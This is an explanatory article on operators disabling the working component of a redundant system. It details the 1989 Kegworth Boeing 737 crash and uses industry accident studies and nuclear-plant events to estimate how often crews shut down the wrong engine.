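# Operator misdiagnosis of failing components in redundant automated systems

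## Redundancy, fault location and the cost of disabling the wrong component

An airliner with two engines can climb, cruise and land on either of them, as regulators require. Sallee and Gibbons wrote in *Propulsion System Malfunction Plus Inappropriate Crew Response* (1998), a study by the American and European aerospace industry associations, that a transport aircraft must be able to keep flying safely after its most critical engine fails at the most critical point of the flight. This requirement covers the aircraft's capability, but safety also depends on the crew recognising the malfunction and acting on the right engine.

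Suppose the left engine of a twin-engine aircraft starts to bang and shake, and the pilots shut down the right one. The designers planned for one engine to be damaged while the other stayed healthy, but the pilots now have only the damaged one. If it stops, the aircraft has no thrust until they restart the engine they turned off, and they may not have the height or time to do that. A Boeing 737 crew made this mistake in January 1989, in the accident covered by Trimble's *Boeing 737-400, G-OBME near Kegworth, Leicestershire* (1990).

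The same error can occur wherever a person manages equipment with a spare, such as pumps in a chemical works, cooling loops in a nuclear plant or servers in a data centre. If the operator disables the working part instead of the failed one, a single fault that the system could have survived becomes a total loss. Aviation has the fullest record of such errors.

### From indication to response

Redundancy means having more components than the task needs, so that the system still works when one fails. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Commendable Nuclear Safety Catch at the Susquehanna Nuclear Plant* gives a simple example of two pumps where one is enough. Redundant components may all run together and share the load, as aircraft engines do, or one may work while another waits on standby. In a third arrangement, called voting, three or more components do the same job and the system follows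 the majority. Voting is common for sensors and flight computers.

The type of redundancy affects how easily an operator can find a fault. If one of three voting sensors drifts, the other two outvote it, and the disagreement shows which one is faulty. With only two sensors, a disagreement shows that one is wrong but not which one. A standby pump may be out of action without anyone noticing until it is needed.

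An indication is any sign of a component's state available to the operator, such as a gauge reading, an alarm, a noise, a smell or a vibration. The operator must first use indications to establish that something has failed (detection), then to identify which component failed (fault location, which engineers also call isolation). The operator only then chooses a response, such as throttling the component back, switching it off or leaving it alone.

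A crew can detect a fault immediately and still need several minutes to locate it. In one 1993 incident that Sallee and Gibbons describe, a twin-engine jet was climbing away from a low approach when its crew felt several hard engine surges. A surge, also called a compressor stall, is a breakdown of the airflow through a jet engine, with loud bangs and shaking. The crew knew at once that something was wrong, but the instruments for both engines were oscillating, perhaps a little more on the right, and they could not tell which engine was at fault. They pulled both throttles back and kept both engines running, which did not require them to guess, while an engineer went aft to look. He saw the right engine moving about relative to the wing. About three minutes after first reducing power, the pilots brought that engine to idle, and the surging stopped.

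### Misdiagnosis and slip

In a wrong shutdown, an operator disables a working component in response to a fault in another. Sallee and Gibbons distinguish two ways this can happen. In a misdiagnosis, the operator is wrong about which component has failed or what is wrong with it. In a slip, the operator diagnoses the fault correctly but disables the wrong component.

In 1985, the crew of a twin-engine jet seem to have misdiagnosed which engine was failing. The airframe began to shudder in cruise at 39,000 feet. The pilots brought the left engine to idle and, when the shuddering continued, shut it down. The shuddering stopped only as the aircraft descended through 29,000 feet. They restarted the left engine on the way down and made a precautionary landing. Inspectors then found damage in the right engine's compressor and nothing wrong with the left engine. The short narrative does not report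 what the pilots were thinking, but they acted on the left engine in two separate steps, so it seems much more likely that they believed it was failing than that they moved the wrong control by accident.

In 1982, a bearing failed in the No. 2 engine of a four-engine aircraft climbing out of Jeddah. The captain ordered the crew to shut that engine down, but the flight engineer pulled the fire handle for No. 1. He saw a light showing that the No. 1 fuel valve had closed, realised his slip, and pulled the No. 2 handle as well. The crew restarted No. 1 and landed on three engines.

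The valve light helped because someone who has made a slip knows what he meant to do, so the first indication that contradicts his intention can expose the error. The 1985 crew had no such help, because their controls did exactly what they intended. The only sign of their mistake was that the shuddering continued, and they would have had to connect it to the engine they had left running.

Slips can also happen without a fault. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Information Notice No. 84-58* (1984), a circular to the country's reactor operators, describes an event at the Hatch 2 reactor on 17 August 1982. With the reactor at full power, staff were taking one of two cooling-water loops, loop B, out of service for maintenance when they closed a valve on loop A by mistake. This disabled both loops and left the plant without its means of removing residual heat after an accident. Because nothing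 had failed, this was not strictly a wrong shutdown, but it had the same effect on redundancy.

Errors of this kind can stay hidden on standby equipment, whereas a crew notices far sooner when an engine stops in flight. At Turkey Point 3 in April 1983, one auxiliary feedwater pump was already out of service when operators misidentified valves and cut off steam to the other two. The valves stayed closed for five days while the reactor ran at full power. The NRC had at least 50 further reports of work on the wrong unit, the wrong system or the wrong "train" (one of several redundant sets of equipment), and a separate NRC review found 13 new wrong-unit and wrong-train events between August 1983 and August 1984.

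### Skill, rule and knowledge

Researchers often sort operators' errors by the kind of mental control behind them. Jens Rasmussen of Denmark's Risø National Laboratory set out this scheme in *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983). He had designed a reactor control room and studied how technicians find faults in electronic circuits, according to Surfing Complexity's *From Rasmussen to Moylan* (2026). Skill-based behaviour runs smoothly and without conscious control once the person has formed an intention, such as reaching for a familiar lever. In rule-based behaviour, the person recognises a situation and applies a stored rule. In knowledge-based behaviour, the person has no rule to apply and must reason from a mental model of how the system works.

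One engine shutdown can involve all three levels. The pilots reason about unfamiliar symptoms (knowledge), choose the procedure that fits their conclusion (rule), and carry it out from practice (skill). Slips occur at the skill level, while a misdiagnosis starts at the rule or knowledge level, when the operator matches the symptoms to the wrong rule or reasons from a faulty model of the system.

Operators find it hard to switch from following rules to reasoning, and Rasmussen illustrates this with testimony from the operators at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant where a reactor core partly melted in 1979. One of them told Congress that he had taken a high reading on a level gauge to mean there was too much coolant in the system. He was interpreting the gauge according to the emergency procedure, which was written for accidents the designers had foreseen. A colleague said they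 were still trying to work out which procedure to use, but nobody had written one for what was happening.

### The arithmetic of loss

A small calculation can show roughly how much wrong shutdowns matter compared with the failure of both components, which redundancy exists to prevent. The figures are invented for illustration.

In a simple example, a system has two identical components, either of which can do the whole job. Each fails with probability q = 0.0001 per mission. When exactly one has failed, the operator disables the working one in w = 1% of cases.

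The system can lose both components to two independent failures. The probability of that is

q² = 0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.00000001,

or one in a hundred million missions. It can also lose one component to a failure and the other to the operator. The probability that exactly one component fails is 2q(1 − q), which for such a small q is as good as 2q. So the probability of loss by wrong shutdown is about

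2qw = 2 × 0.0001 × 0.01 = 0.000002,

or two in a million. That is 200 times the risk from a double failure, even though the operator gets it right 99 times out of 100. For the two risks to be equal, w would have to fall to q/2, which means one wrong shutdown in 20,000 single failures.

Operator error can remove most of the safety benefit of a second component. With only one component, the system fails once in ten thousand missions. Adding a second makes it ten thousand times safer if the operator is perfect, but only about 50 times safer if w is 1%. The gain cannot exceed 1/(2w), which does not depend on q, so better components cannot raise this limit.

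Better components do reduce the total risk, but they reduce the two parts of it at different speeds:

| Failure probability of each component, q | Loss by two failures, q² | Loss by wrong shutdown, 2qw (w = 1%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.00002 | 20 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00000001 | 0.000002 | 200 |
| 0.00001 | 0.0000000001 | 0.0000002 | 2,000 |

Making each component ten times less likely to fail cuts double failures a hundredfold, because both components have to fail. It cuts wrong shutdowns only tenfold, because a single failure is enough to give the operator a chance to shut down the wrong component. As the hardware improves, the remaining risk therefore depends more on w.

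The calculation assumes that failures are independent, so it leaves out common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several redundant components. The probability of such a failure could easily exceed q². The calculation also assumes that a failed component is useless from the start, whereas a damaged engine may still give enough thrust to reach a runway. Finally, it assumes that no crew recovers from a wrong shutdown. Real crews often do, as in 1982 and 1985, when they restarted the good engine. If operators recovered in nine cases out of ten, the probability of loss by wrong shutdown would drop to 0.0000002, which is still 20 times the risk of a double failure.

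The table also keeps w fixed while q improves, but the aviation record suggests that w may worsen. Engines became far more reliable in the two decades before 1998. Sallee and Gibbons found, however, that crews' mishandling of otherwise harmless engine malfunctions still led to accidents at roughly the same rate per departure. Because malfunctions had become rarer, they concluded that crews had probably become more likely to respond wrongly to each one. By 1998, such accidents had overtaken uncontained failures, in which parts of an engine burst through its casing, as the main contributor to propulsion-related accidents.

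They attribute this largely to lack of exposure. Most pilots of earlier generations could expect to see several engine failures in a career, while many of their successors would never see one, and training did little to make up the difference. The explanation is plausible, but the accident rate is not enough to test it. The rate covers aborted take-offs and losses of control as well as wrong shutdowns, so it does not measure w, and with about three such accidents a year worldwide in commercial service, a modest trend in either direction would be hard to see. If w does rise as failures become rarer, an engine that fails a tenth as often will reduce the losses from wrong shutdowns by less than the factor of ten shown in the table.

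## The Kegworth crash of 1989, step by step

The Boeing 737-400 that crashed near Kegworth, in the English Midlands, had been in service for nine weeks and flown 521 hours. On the evening of 8 January 1989, British Midland Airways was flying it from London Heathrow to Belfast with 118 passengers and eight crew. The captain had 13,176 hours of flying experience, but only 23 on the 400 series, which had new electronic engine displays. The first officer had 3,290 hours, with only 53 on the 400 series. Trimble, the inspector who led the official UK investigation, reconstructed the flight from its data and voice recorders, the wreckage and the pilots' own accounts.

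### The first 20 seconds

At 20:05:05, as the aircraft climbed through 28,300 feet with the first officer flying, the outer part of one blade broke off the fan at the front of the left engine. The unbalanced fan shook the airframe, and the engine began to surge. Its fan speed dropped repeatedly, from 99% to as low as 74%, and its exhaust temperature rose from 780°C to a peak of 900°C. Blade tips rubbed against the soft seals around them, producing acrid fumes. The fumes reached the pilots through the air conditioning, which takes its air from the engines' compressors. The right engine ran steadily throughout.

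The pilots felt the shuddering and smelled burning, but no alarm sounded. The first officer said they had a fire. About eight seconds after the blade broke, the captain disengaged the autopilot and took control. He asked which engine it was, and the first officer answered, "It's the le... it's the right one." Nineteen seconds after the failure, the captain told him to throttle it back. The crew disengaged the autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically, and the first officer closed the right throttle.

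The first officer did not remember what he had seen on the instruments, so Trimble could not establish why he chose that engine. The left engine's readings held fairly steady for about six seconds in the middle of the surging, and he may have looked only then. He had also been flying until moments earlier, so he had probably paid less attention to the engine instruments than a pilot who was only monitoring. The captain said he had looked at the instruments too and found no clear sign of the source. He did not name an engine in either of his orders, first to throttle back and later to shut down.

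### Why the shuddering stopped

The shuddering stopped within a second or two after the crew closed the right throttle. The left engine had recovered, most probably because the crew had disengaged the autothrottle.

During the climb, the autothrottle held each engine's fan at a target speed. If a fan slowed down, the autothrottle opened that engine's throttle further. The damaged left engine could no longer sustain climb power, so it surged, partly recovered and surged again. To protect engines that were slow to respond, the autothrottle set a lower throttle position and a reduced target when a fan fell more than 10% below its target speed. It returned to the full target only after the engine had caught up with the reduced one.

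The crew happened to disengage the autothrottle while this rule was in force. The left throttle stayed slightly further back than climb power required, and this small reduction let the left engine stop surging. The engine began to settle about three seconds later, at a fan speed 3% below its earlier value, while the healthy right engine was running down. Trimble considers this the most probable explanation. The recorder sampled fan speed and throttle position only once a second, too slowly to capture how they were changing.

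The crew thus stopped the symptom while disabling the wrong engine. This was a false confirmation, because the improvement had another cause but seemed to prove their diagnosis right. Trimble thought that the accident would probably not have happened if the left engine had kept surging, and that only an exceptional crew would have questioned such an obvious link between their actions and what followed.

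The pilots could have tested the link by opening the right throttle again. The shuddering would probably not have come back, and they would have had reason to doubt that the right engine had caused it.

### From shutdown to impact

Closing the right throttle was not in itself fatal. Trimble considered it reasonable if the instruments really had shown nothing, provided the captain then also reduced power on the left engine to find out which one was vibrating. Instead, 43 seconds after the failure, the captain ordered the first officer to shut down the right engine. He then held off, remarking that it "seems to be running alright now".

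The crew had more than a minute and a half between closing the throttle and shutting the engine down, but they spent much of it on the radio. London controllers gave them their position and asked where they wanted to land, and the captain called his company. The voice recording contains no sign that either pilot checked the engine instruments again. At 2 minutes 7 seconds, the first officer cut off the right engine's fuel.

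The captain later said that the smell and smoke then cleared from the flight deck, which finally convinced him. He also recalled that they had lessened as soon as the throttle closed. The first officer's words at the time only weakly support this, since he said before the shutdown that things had stabilised but "we've still got the smoke".

The captain reduced power on the left engine for the descent to East Midlands Airport, and at low power it ran well enough. He flew by hand, while the first officer handled the radio and spent two minutes trying to enter the new destination into the flight computer. At 7 minutes 23 seconds the captain began to review the evidence, asking what indications they had actually had. Air traffic control interrupted with a new heading, a descent clearance and a change of frequency, and he did not return to the subject.

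About 15 minutes after the failure, the pilot needed more power to level off at 3,000 feet. The left engine supplied it, but its vibration reading rose to the top of the gauge. The engine abruptly lost thrust 53 seconds before impact, 2.4 nautical miles from the runway. The broken piece of blade had probably lodged in the engine's intake lining, and Trimble concluded that vibration had shaken it loose into the fan.

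The captain immediately called for the right engine to be restarted. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *British Midland Flight 92, G-OBME* notes that starting an engine in flight can take up to three minutes. The aircraft was also flying too slowly for the oncoming air to turn the engine fast enough, so the crew would have needed compressed air from the auxiliary power unit, a small turbine they had started but not connected to the engine. The handbook's drill for the loss of both engines covered restarting only the left one. Trimble doubted that even a suitable drill would have worked in the time left.

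A fire warning for the left engine sounded 36 seconds before impact, the first alarm of the emergency to identify an engine. The aircraft struck a field beside the M1 motorway and then the embankment on the far side, and stopped about 900 metres short of the runway. Thirty-nine passengers died at the scene and eight more later. Seventy-four of the 79 survivors had serious injuries.

### Which observation separated left from right

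The pilots had evidence pointing to the left engine for much of the flight, but the most useful observation changed as that engine recovered and the right one stopped.

| Time after the blade broke | What the crew were doing | Observation that would best have separated the engines |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 19 seconds | Choosing an engine | Vibration gauges: left at its maximum of 5 units, right below 1 |
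| 20 seconds to 2 min 7 s | Closing the right throttle, then shutting the engine down | Left vibration gauge, still at 5 although the shuddering had stopped |
| About 7 min 23 s | Reviewing the symptoms | The cabin crew's account of flames from the left engine |
| About 15 min | Adding power on the left engine | Left vibration gauge, back at 5 |
| 18 min 44 s onwards | Trying to restart the right engine | The loss of thrust itself, too late to help |

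The vibration gauge was the best single clue because it kept showing which engine was failing. The left engine's fuel flow also continued to fluctuate after the right throttle closed, and the pilots missed that too. The left engine's fan speed and exhaust temperature fluctuated for about 20 seconds, then steadied. Its exhaust temperature stayed about 50°C above its earlier value, but once the right engine was at idle, the pilots had no healthy engine at the same power to compare it with. Trimble's team tested the vibration equipment from the wreckage and found that the gauge would reach its maximum within two seconds with an imbalance this large. It then stayed there for at least three minutes. The team needed the tests because the flight recorder stored vibration only once every 64 seconds.

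By the time of the captain's review, the gauge reading had dropped and no other engine instrument showed the damage, so he could have identified the damaged engine more easily by asking the people in the cabin. Many passengers and the three attendants at the back had seen fire or sparks from the left engine. After the shutdown he did call the senior cabin attendant forward, but he asked only whether there had been smoke in the cabin. The attendant said there had been, which did not show which engine was damaged.

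The captain then told the passengers that the right engine had given trouble. Many who had seen the fire were puzzled, but none of them told the cabin crew. Trimble suggested that passengers assume a pilot already knows the state of his aircraft, and that some may have thought he said "right" by mistake. The three attendants said they had not heard which engine he named. Cabin crew also avoid disturbing pilots during an emergency. Trimble judged that any one of the three attendants could have prevented the accident by speaking up, although airline training had not prepared them for this.

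The aircraft's motion was a weaker clue. In the 11 seconds before the right throttle closed, the aircraft rolled 16 degrees to the left. The captain did not correct the roll, and Trimble took this as a sign that the captain had not felt the loss of thrust on that side.

The vibration gauge was most useful when the captain raised power at 3,000 feet, 4 minutes 40 seconds before impact. Only the left engine was running, so the maximum reading could not have come from the right one, but neither pilot remarked on it. The FAA notes that the right engine could still have been restarted with compressed air at that point.

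### Why nobody looked at the gauge

The captain told investigators that he rarely included the vibration gauges in his scan because he thought them unreliable. His distrust had good historical grounds, because earlier monitors had picked up vibration from many sources besides the engines. Operators had removed them from the Boeing 707, Concorde, the DC-9 (which he used to fly) and some Boeing 747s, and some British companies had permission to fly with theirs disconnected. The newer system on the 737-400 filtered out any vibration that did not match the speed of an engine's rotating parts, but his training had not drawn his attention to this improvement. The first officer had never flown another jet, and nobody had taught him to use the gauges to find a fault.

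The vibration gauge was also hard to see. The aircraft's electronic display had replaced separate dials with lights around the edge of each scale, which came on one at a time to imitate the tip of a moving pointer. The vibration gauge was on the smaller, secondary panel and had no numerical readout or warning light. At its maximum, the left engine's pointer was close to a more prominent oil-quantity figure in the same colour.

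Trimble's organisation, the Air Accidents Investigation Branch, surveyed pilots about the display in May and June 1989. The 120 respondents, 53 of whom flew for British Midland, made up over 90% of British pilots with experience of the display.

| Survey result | British Midland pilots | Other pilots | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred mechanical pointers | 74% | 58% | 64% |
| Thought the display did not draw attention effectively to rapid changes | 64% | 39% | not given |

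Most pilots thought the display showed readings clearly, and fewer than 10% had found it difficult to convert to. They complained mainly that changes were hard to notice, and 43 pilots commented that the light pointers were too small or inconspicuous. Trimble treated the preference for mechanical pointers with caution, because pilots tend to favour what they know and the display was still new. British Midland's pilots may also have judged it more harshly because of the crash. But 39% of the pilots at other airlines also found it poor at drawing attention, which is hard to explain by British Midland's own experience.

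Investigators also played the recorded data through the same type of display in a Boeing simulator, where the left fan-speed gauge fluctuated the most. They found no malfunction in further tests on the hardware from the wreck. A separate human-factors assessment concluded that the display gave accurate information but that its layout, small light pointers and lighting needed more thought. The American and British regulators had certified the display in October 1988, and Trimble found no sign that anyone had thoroughly evaluated how well it informed ordinary airline pilots.

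He nevertheless attributed the misdiagnosis to haste, not to incorrect readings on the display. He argued that with more time, the pilots should have seen that the right engine was normal and the left one erratic. An incident five months later casts some doubt on this. On 9 June 1989, a fan blade broke in the left engine of a Dan Air 737-400, with almost the same initial symptoms. The captain looked repeatedly at the main engine instruments and thought the two engines matched, although the flight recorder showed the left one running down. He identified the damaged engine from the vibration gauge alone. Investigators never explained why his account differed from the recording.

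Two days later a British Midland crew had a blade failure in a right engine. They saw high vibration and a low, fluctuating fan speed, throttled back the correct engine and landed safely. Both June crews used the vibration gauge that the Kegworth pilots had overlooked, which shows that it could identify the failing engine in flight. However, their responses are not a fair test of what an unwarned crew would have done, because the investigators had publicly summarised the accident in March and any British 737-400 pilot had reason to know about it. The Dan Air captain's experience suggests that extra time would have helped the Kegworth crew only if they had spent it looking at that gauge.

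### Smoke, checklists and training

The captain said he also suspected the right engine because he thought the smoke was coming forward from the passenger cabin, and he believed that the cabin's air came mostly from that engine. This reasoning would have worked fairly well on other aircraft he had flown. But on the 737-400, the left engine also supplied part of the cabin's air, and it fed the flight deck through a separate branch before its air mixed with air from the right engine. So smoke on the flight deck was, if anything, a reason to suspect the left engine.

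Trimble doubted that this theory had much influence on the first decision. The captain had only seconds to think and did not yet know there was smoke in the cabin. He more likely accepted the first officer's answer, believing it came from the instruments.

The written procedures were only partly helpful. One checklist covered high vibration and another covered air-conditioning smoke, but none covered the two together, and neither problem alone called for an engine shutdown. The vibration procedure, which Boeing had issued in March 1988, required pilots to reduce power until the gauge fell below 4 units, so they could follow it only by looking at the gauge. The smoke checklist called for switching off the right and then the left air-conditioning unit in turn to see whether the smoke stopped. The crew might have traced the smoke to the left side if they had worked through this checklist early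 enough, although the fumes could also have faded on their own. The pilots instead began the checklist for engine failure and shutdown, which assumed that they had already identified the faulty engine.

Boeing and British Midland both taught pilots not to act until they had positively identified a problem, but the practical training prepared them less well for this failure. The two pilots had learned about the new display on a one-day course because the airline had no simulator fitted with it. A pilot was therefore likely to see an abnormal reading on it for the first time in flight, during an engine failure. In the simulators the two pilots had used, virtually every engine problem ended in a shutdown, and no exercise combined vibration with fumes. Trimble thought it unsurprising that under pressure they did what they had practised.

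### Contributing factors and recommendations

Trimble gave the cause of the accident as the shutdown of the right engine after a blade had broken in the left, which later lost most of its thrust. He listed five factors behind the crew's response:

1. The vibration, noise, shuddering and smell of fire together lay outside the pilots' training and experience.
2. The pilots reacted too soon, contrary to their training.
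3. They did not take in the engine readings before closing the right throttle.
4. The noise and shuddering stopped as they closed it, which persuaded them that they had found the faulty engine.
5. Nobody told them about the flames that many people on board had seen coming from the left engine.

Haste explains the first 20 seconds well, but not the shutdown as well, which came more than a minute and a half later. By then the pilots had time to check but saw no need to, because the shuddering had stopped. The fourth factor therefore seems the most important for the shutdown, and the fifth for the next quarter of an hour, when someone from the cabin could still have corrected them.

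Twelve of Trimble's 31 recommendations deal with what crews can see, know or practise, while most of the others concern the engines, seats and cabin structure. He asked for an alert on each vibration gauge that would activate at the maximum reading, and thought it would probably have prevented the error. He also asked for training on the value of the gauges, simulator practice with electronic displays and a procedure for vibration combined with smoke. He said regulators should test new displays on ordinary airline pilots before approving them.

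Other recommendations addressed the interrupted review and the unreported flames. Trimble recommended that air traffic controllers consider offering a crew in an emergency its own radio frequency, and that pilots and cabin attendants train together. He also wanted pilots to practise decisions that no checklist covers. He asked the British regulator to speed up research into external cameras, since the pilots would probably have avoided the accident if they could have seen the left engine.

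## How often crews shut down a working engine, and by what kinds of error

Between 1959 and 1996, crews of large jets shut down or throttled back a working engine at least 27 times, according to Sallee and Gibbons. Only one of these events was fatal, and the symptoms listed for it (vibration, a smell and engine surge) match those of the Kegworth crash.

In December 1994 a Jetstream 31, a small twin-engine turboprop, crashed near Raleigh-Durham airport in North Carolina, killing 15 passengers and two crew. The captain had taken an ignition light as a sign that the left engine had failed, but both engines were still producing power when the aircraft hit the ground. The FAA then asked the aerospace industry to examine similar accidents. Sallee and Gibbons led the resulting study, carried out by a group of manufacturers, regulators, investigators, airlines and pilots' associations.

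### How the study gathered its cases

The group looked for events in which one engine malfunctioned in a way that should have been harmless and the pilots responded inappropriately. Each manufacturer supplied what it knew about its own products, and the level of detail varied widely. The jet data contain 79 events, including 34 accidents, involving Western-built commercial aircraft weighing more than 60,000 pounds (about 27 tonnes).

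| What the crew did | Events | Accidents | Share that became accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected a take-off, usually too late | 30 | 16 | 53% |
| Shut down (23) or throttled back (4) a working engine | 27 | 2 | 7% |
| Lost control of the aircraft | 14 | 12 | 86% |
| Other | 8 | 4 | 50% |

Wrong-engine errors rarely ended in an accident, probably because a crew with enough height can restart a good engine or reopen its throttle. The true share of these errors that ended in an accident may be lower than 7%, since manufacturers hear about nearly every accident but not about every mistake that a crew corrected. One accident matches Kegworth. In the second, the crew throttled back the working engine after a loud bang and a loss of power, and the aircraft was destroyed.

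The count of 27 is slightly low even on the study's own evidence. The "other" category holds two more shutdowns of working engines, including the 1982 slip on the climb out of Jeddah. The second was in 1994, when a control tower told the crew of a three-engine jet that flames were coming from what looked like the No. 1 engine. The crew shut down No. 1 and rejected the take-off, but vibration continued until the No. 2 engine stopped by itself.

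Engine surge occurred in 15 of the 27 wrong-engine events (56%). It was about as common among all 79 events (63%), so surging does not seem to lead crews to the wrong engine more often than into other errors. Of the remaining wrong-engine events, three involved a stuck throttle and two a fire warning.

### A rough estimate of the error rate

The 79 events cannot show what share of malfunctions crews mishandle, because the study did not count the crews who handled them well. For example, it describes the 1993 flight on which an engineer went aft and spotted the surging engine, but leaves it out of the totals, presumably because that crew responded well.

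According to an FAA letter of March 1996, which Sallee and Gibbons reprint, crew error had led to roughly one accident for every 700 engine failures or shutdowns on two-engine aircraft with no dedicated warning of engine failure. The jet data contain 27 wrong-engine events for every 34 accidents. If the same proportion applied to the FAA's figure, crews would have disabled or throttled back a working engine about once in 880 failures. That would put w, the chance of a wrong shutdown after a single failure, at about 0.1%.

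This estimate is accurate only to an order of magnitude. The two datasets cover different mixes of aircraft, and unreported errors would raise the estimate. The FAA's count of failures probably omits surges that ended without a shutdown, and including them would lower the estimate. The letter also gives a much lower accident rate for three-engine aircraft that did have a failure warning, about one in 7,500, which would put w near 0.01%. Those aircraft also differed from the twins in other ways, so the difference in rates does not isolate the warning's effect.

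Even 0.1% is a tenth of the 1% assumed in the earlier illustration. At that rate, with the same component failure probability of 0.0001, wrong shutdowns would still be 20 times as frequent as double failures. But if crews recovered from 25 of every 27 wrong shutdowns, as in the jet data, the remaining losses would be about 1.5 times those from double failures.

### Turboprops

The turboprop data are poorer. The group started with 114 events and kept 75 that met its criteria. Few of the aircraft carried flight data recorders and few of the crews survived, so the group often could not tell whether the pilots had recognised the malfunction.

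Crews shut down an engine in 13 of the turboprop events, and in six of these they chose the wrong one. Three of the six happened on training flights, when an instructor deliberately throttled back one engine and the student shut down the other, even though there was no real malfunction to cause confusion.

The dataset contains only flights that went badly and omits every crew that shut down the failed engine and landed normally, so six out of 13 does not mean that turboprop crews choose the wrong engine almost half the time. The figure does suggest that the mistake is harder to recover from in a turboprop. Half of the turboprop accidents occurred during take-off, when a crew has little height in which to restart an engine.

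### The 218 errors

Human-factors specialists reviewed the 79 jet events again and identified 218 errors. They classified each error by the stage at which it occurred, using a scheme adapted from Rasmussen and the psychologist James Reason.

| Stage | Errors | Share of errors | Events with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting that something is wrong | 18 | 8% | 18 |
| Interpreting what is wrong, and where | 81 | 37% | 58 |
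| Choosing a strategy or procedure | 47 | 22% | 44 |
| Carrying out the action | 72 | 33% | 47 |

Most events, like Kegworth, involved a chain of errors. The average was 2.8 errors per event, the highest was nine, and only two events involved just one.

Crews usually noticed that something was wrong but misjudged what it was. The specialists attributed 55 of the 81 interpretation errors to how pilots processed information and 26 to gaps in their knowledge. In 22 events, crews reacted to one or two striking cues, such as a bang or a yaw, without combining them with the other evidence. The same failure to combine information led crews to act on the wrong engine in seven instances.

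The specialists also found slips or lapses in 18 of the 79 events. A lapse means leaving out a step, such as forgetting to turn off the fuel pumps after an engine fire. Because the 18 were counted across all 79 events, some may not involve disabling the wrong engine.

The figures show that both misdiagnosis and slips led crews to the wrong engine, but they do not give the proportion of each. The 27 wrong-engine events cannot be divided into seven misdiagnoses, 18 slips and two others, because one event can contain both a misdiagnosis and a slip. Crews can also misdiagnose a fault for reasons other than failing to combine the evidence, such as a false belief about how two systems interact or a failure to ask a colleague what he has seen.

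The closest comparison is R. M. Wildzunas's study of wrong-engine shutdowns in US Army helicopters, which used a survey and a simulator. Sallee and Gibbons report that diagnosis and action again produced the most errors, while his simulator pilots made very few in choosing a procedure. This difference from the jet events makes sense, because 21 of those events involved a decision to reject a take-off too late, which has no close counterpart in a task built around shutting down an engine. Sallee and Gibbons also found similar patterns in studies of other pilots and took this as support for their results. However, several of those studies used related classification schemes, so some of the agreement may come from the shared categories.

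The classification also depends heavily on how much investigators knew. The specialists recorded no errors in setting goals, because the event summaries contained too little information to infer the pilots' goals. A simpler sorting into skill, rule and knowledge errors has the same problem. Knowledge errors, alone or combined with another type, account for 43% of the jet results and none of the turboprop results. Turboprop pilots surely reason about unfamiliar faults too, but their reasoning is harder to reconstruct when there is no recorder and no survivor to interview.

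### Severe events after 2000

The *3rd Technical Report On Propulsion System and Auxiliary Power Unit* (2017), by the FAA and the American manufacturers' association AIA, covers 2001 to 2012 and sets a higher threshold for inclusion than the earlier official data. Its main tables list events that caused deaths or serious injuries, destroyed the aircraft, or led to a complete and lasting loss of power in flight. They include every engine-related cause, from bird strikes to empty fuel tanks.

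On this measure, jets had 51 severe events in 336 million flights, and turboprops had 21 in 37 million, a rate nearly four times as high. The FAA and AIA warn that reporting was most complete for major airlines and that some smaller aircraft types may have had no events reported, so the real gap could be wider.

A team of manufacturers and regulators then reviewed the worst of these events in the FAA's *Continued Airworthiness Assessment Methodology* (2021) and found that crew factors contributed more than any other cause. This category includes both mishandled malfunctions and errors in operating healthy engines. The review lists each of its 43 events under a single main cause, whereas the 2017 tables could list one event under several. It attributes ten of the 43 to crew responses to malfunctions, five in jets and five in turboprops. The summaries describe a crew disabling or idling the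 working engine in only two of the ten, a turboprop in 2001 and a jet in 2003.

| Dataset | Period | What it counts | Wrong shutdowns from which the crew recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sallee and Gibbons, jet data | 1959–1996 | Accidents and incidents in which a crew mishandled a harmless malfunction | Included where a manufacturer had a record |
| FAA and AIA, main tables | 2001–2012 | Severe events from any engine-related cause | Mostly excluded |
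| FAA review | 2001–2012 | Severe events, each under one main cause | Mostly excluded |

Two cases in 12 years do not show that wrong shutdowns have become rare. The later threshold would have excluded most of the 27 events in the jet data, because those crews landed safely.

The definition of a mishandled malfunction also changed, from an inappropriate response in Sallee and Gibbons to a departure from published procedures or training in the FAA review. The two definitions could give different results for a crew that faced symptoms no checklist covered.

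### Whether crews got worse

Sallee and Gibbons inferred from the level accident rate that crews had got worse. That rate is the product of three quantities:

accidents per departure = malfunctions per departure × share mishandled × share of mishandled malfunctions that become accidents.

If the first quantity falls and the product does not, at least one of the others must have risen, though not necessarily the second. Crews might make errors as often as before, but in situations that leave them less chance to recover.

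Large jets also had only about one such accident a year in commercial service. Ten accidents in a decade is consistent with a long-run average of about five to 18 per decade, so the underlying rate could have halved without producing a clear trend. Incomplete reporting is less likely to explain the level rate, since few accidents to large jets go unrecorded.

A more serious objection comes from the study's separate analysis of rejected take-offs in the fleet powered by General Electric and its joint venture CFM International. It covered take-offs that crews rejected above V1, the speed beyond which they should normally continue even if an engine fails. The number of these errors had grown in line with departures, but the rate per alarming malfunction had stayed constant.

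These two findings imply that alarming malfunctions had not become rarer per departure in that fleet. The industry generally measured reliability by the rate of engine shutdowns in flight, which includes many undramatic faults. If engineers had mainly eliminated those, the remaining malfunctions would be harder to handle on average, and the accident rate could stay level without crews becoming less skilled. Modern engines may also make diagnosis harder because many recover from a surge before their exhaust temperature exceeds its limit, which Sallee and Gibbons say removes a clue to which engine surged.

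Lack of practice remains a plausible cause of these errors. The study estimates that a pilot will experience an average of only 0.7 to 0.9 malfunctions such as a power loss or a high-power surge in a career. In the analysis of rejected take-offs, crew experience alone did not appear to affect the chance of an error, but this is a weak test of the idea because a pilot can fly for thousands of hours without an engine failure.

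The FAA review later extended the analysis of rejected take-offs to cover 1973 to 2018. It divided the number of take-offs rejected above V1 by the number of startling engine symptoms at more than 100 knots. On a three-year average, this ratio peaked at 0.2 in the mid-1980s, or one error for every five symptoms. It averaged 0.002 for about ten years after 2000, then settled at about 0.01. Per symptom, crews in the 2010s made this error about a twentieth as often as at the peak, although engine failures had become rarer still.

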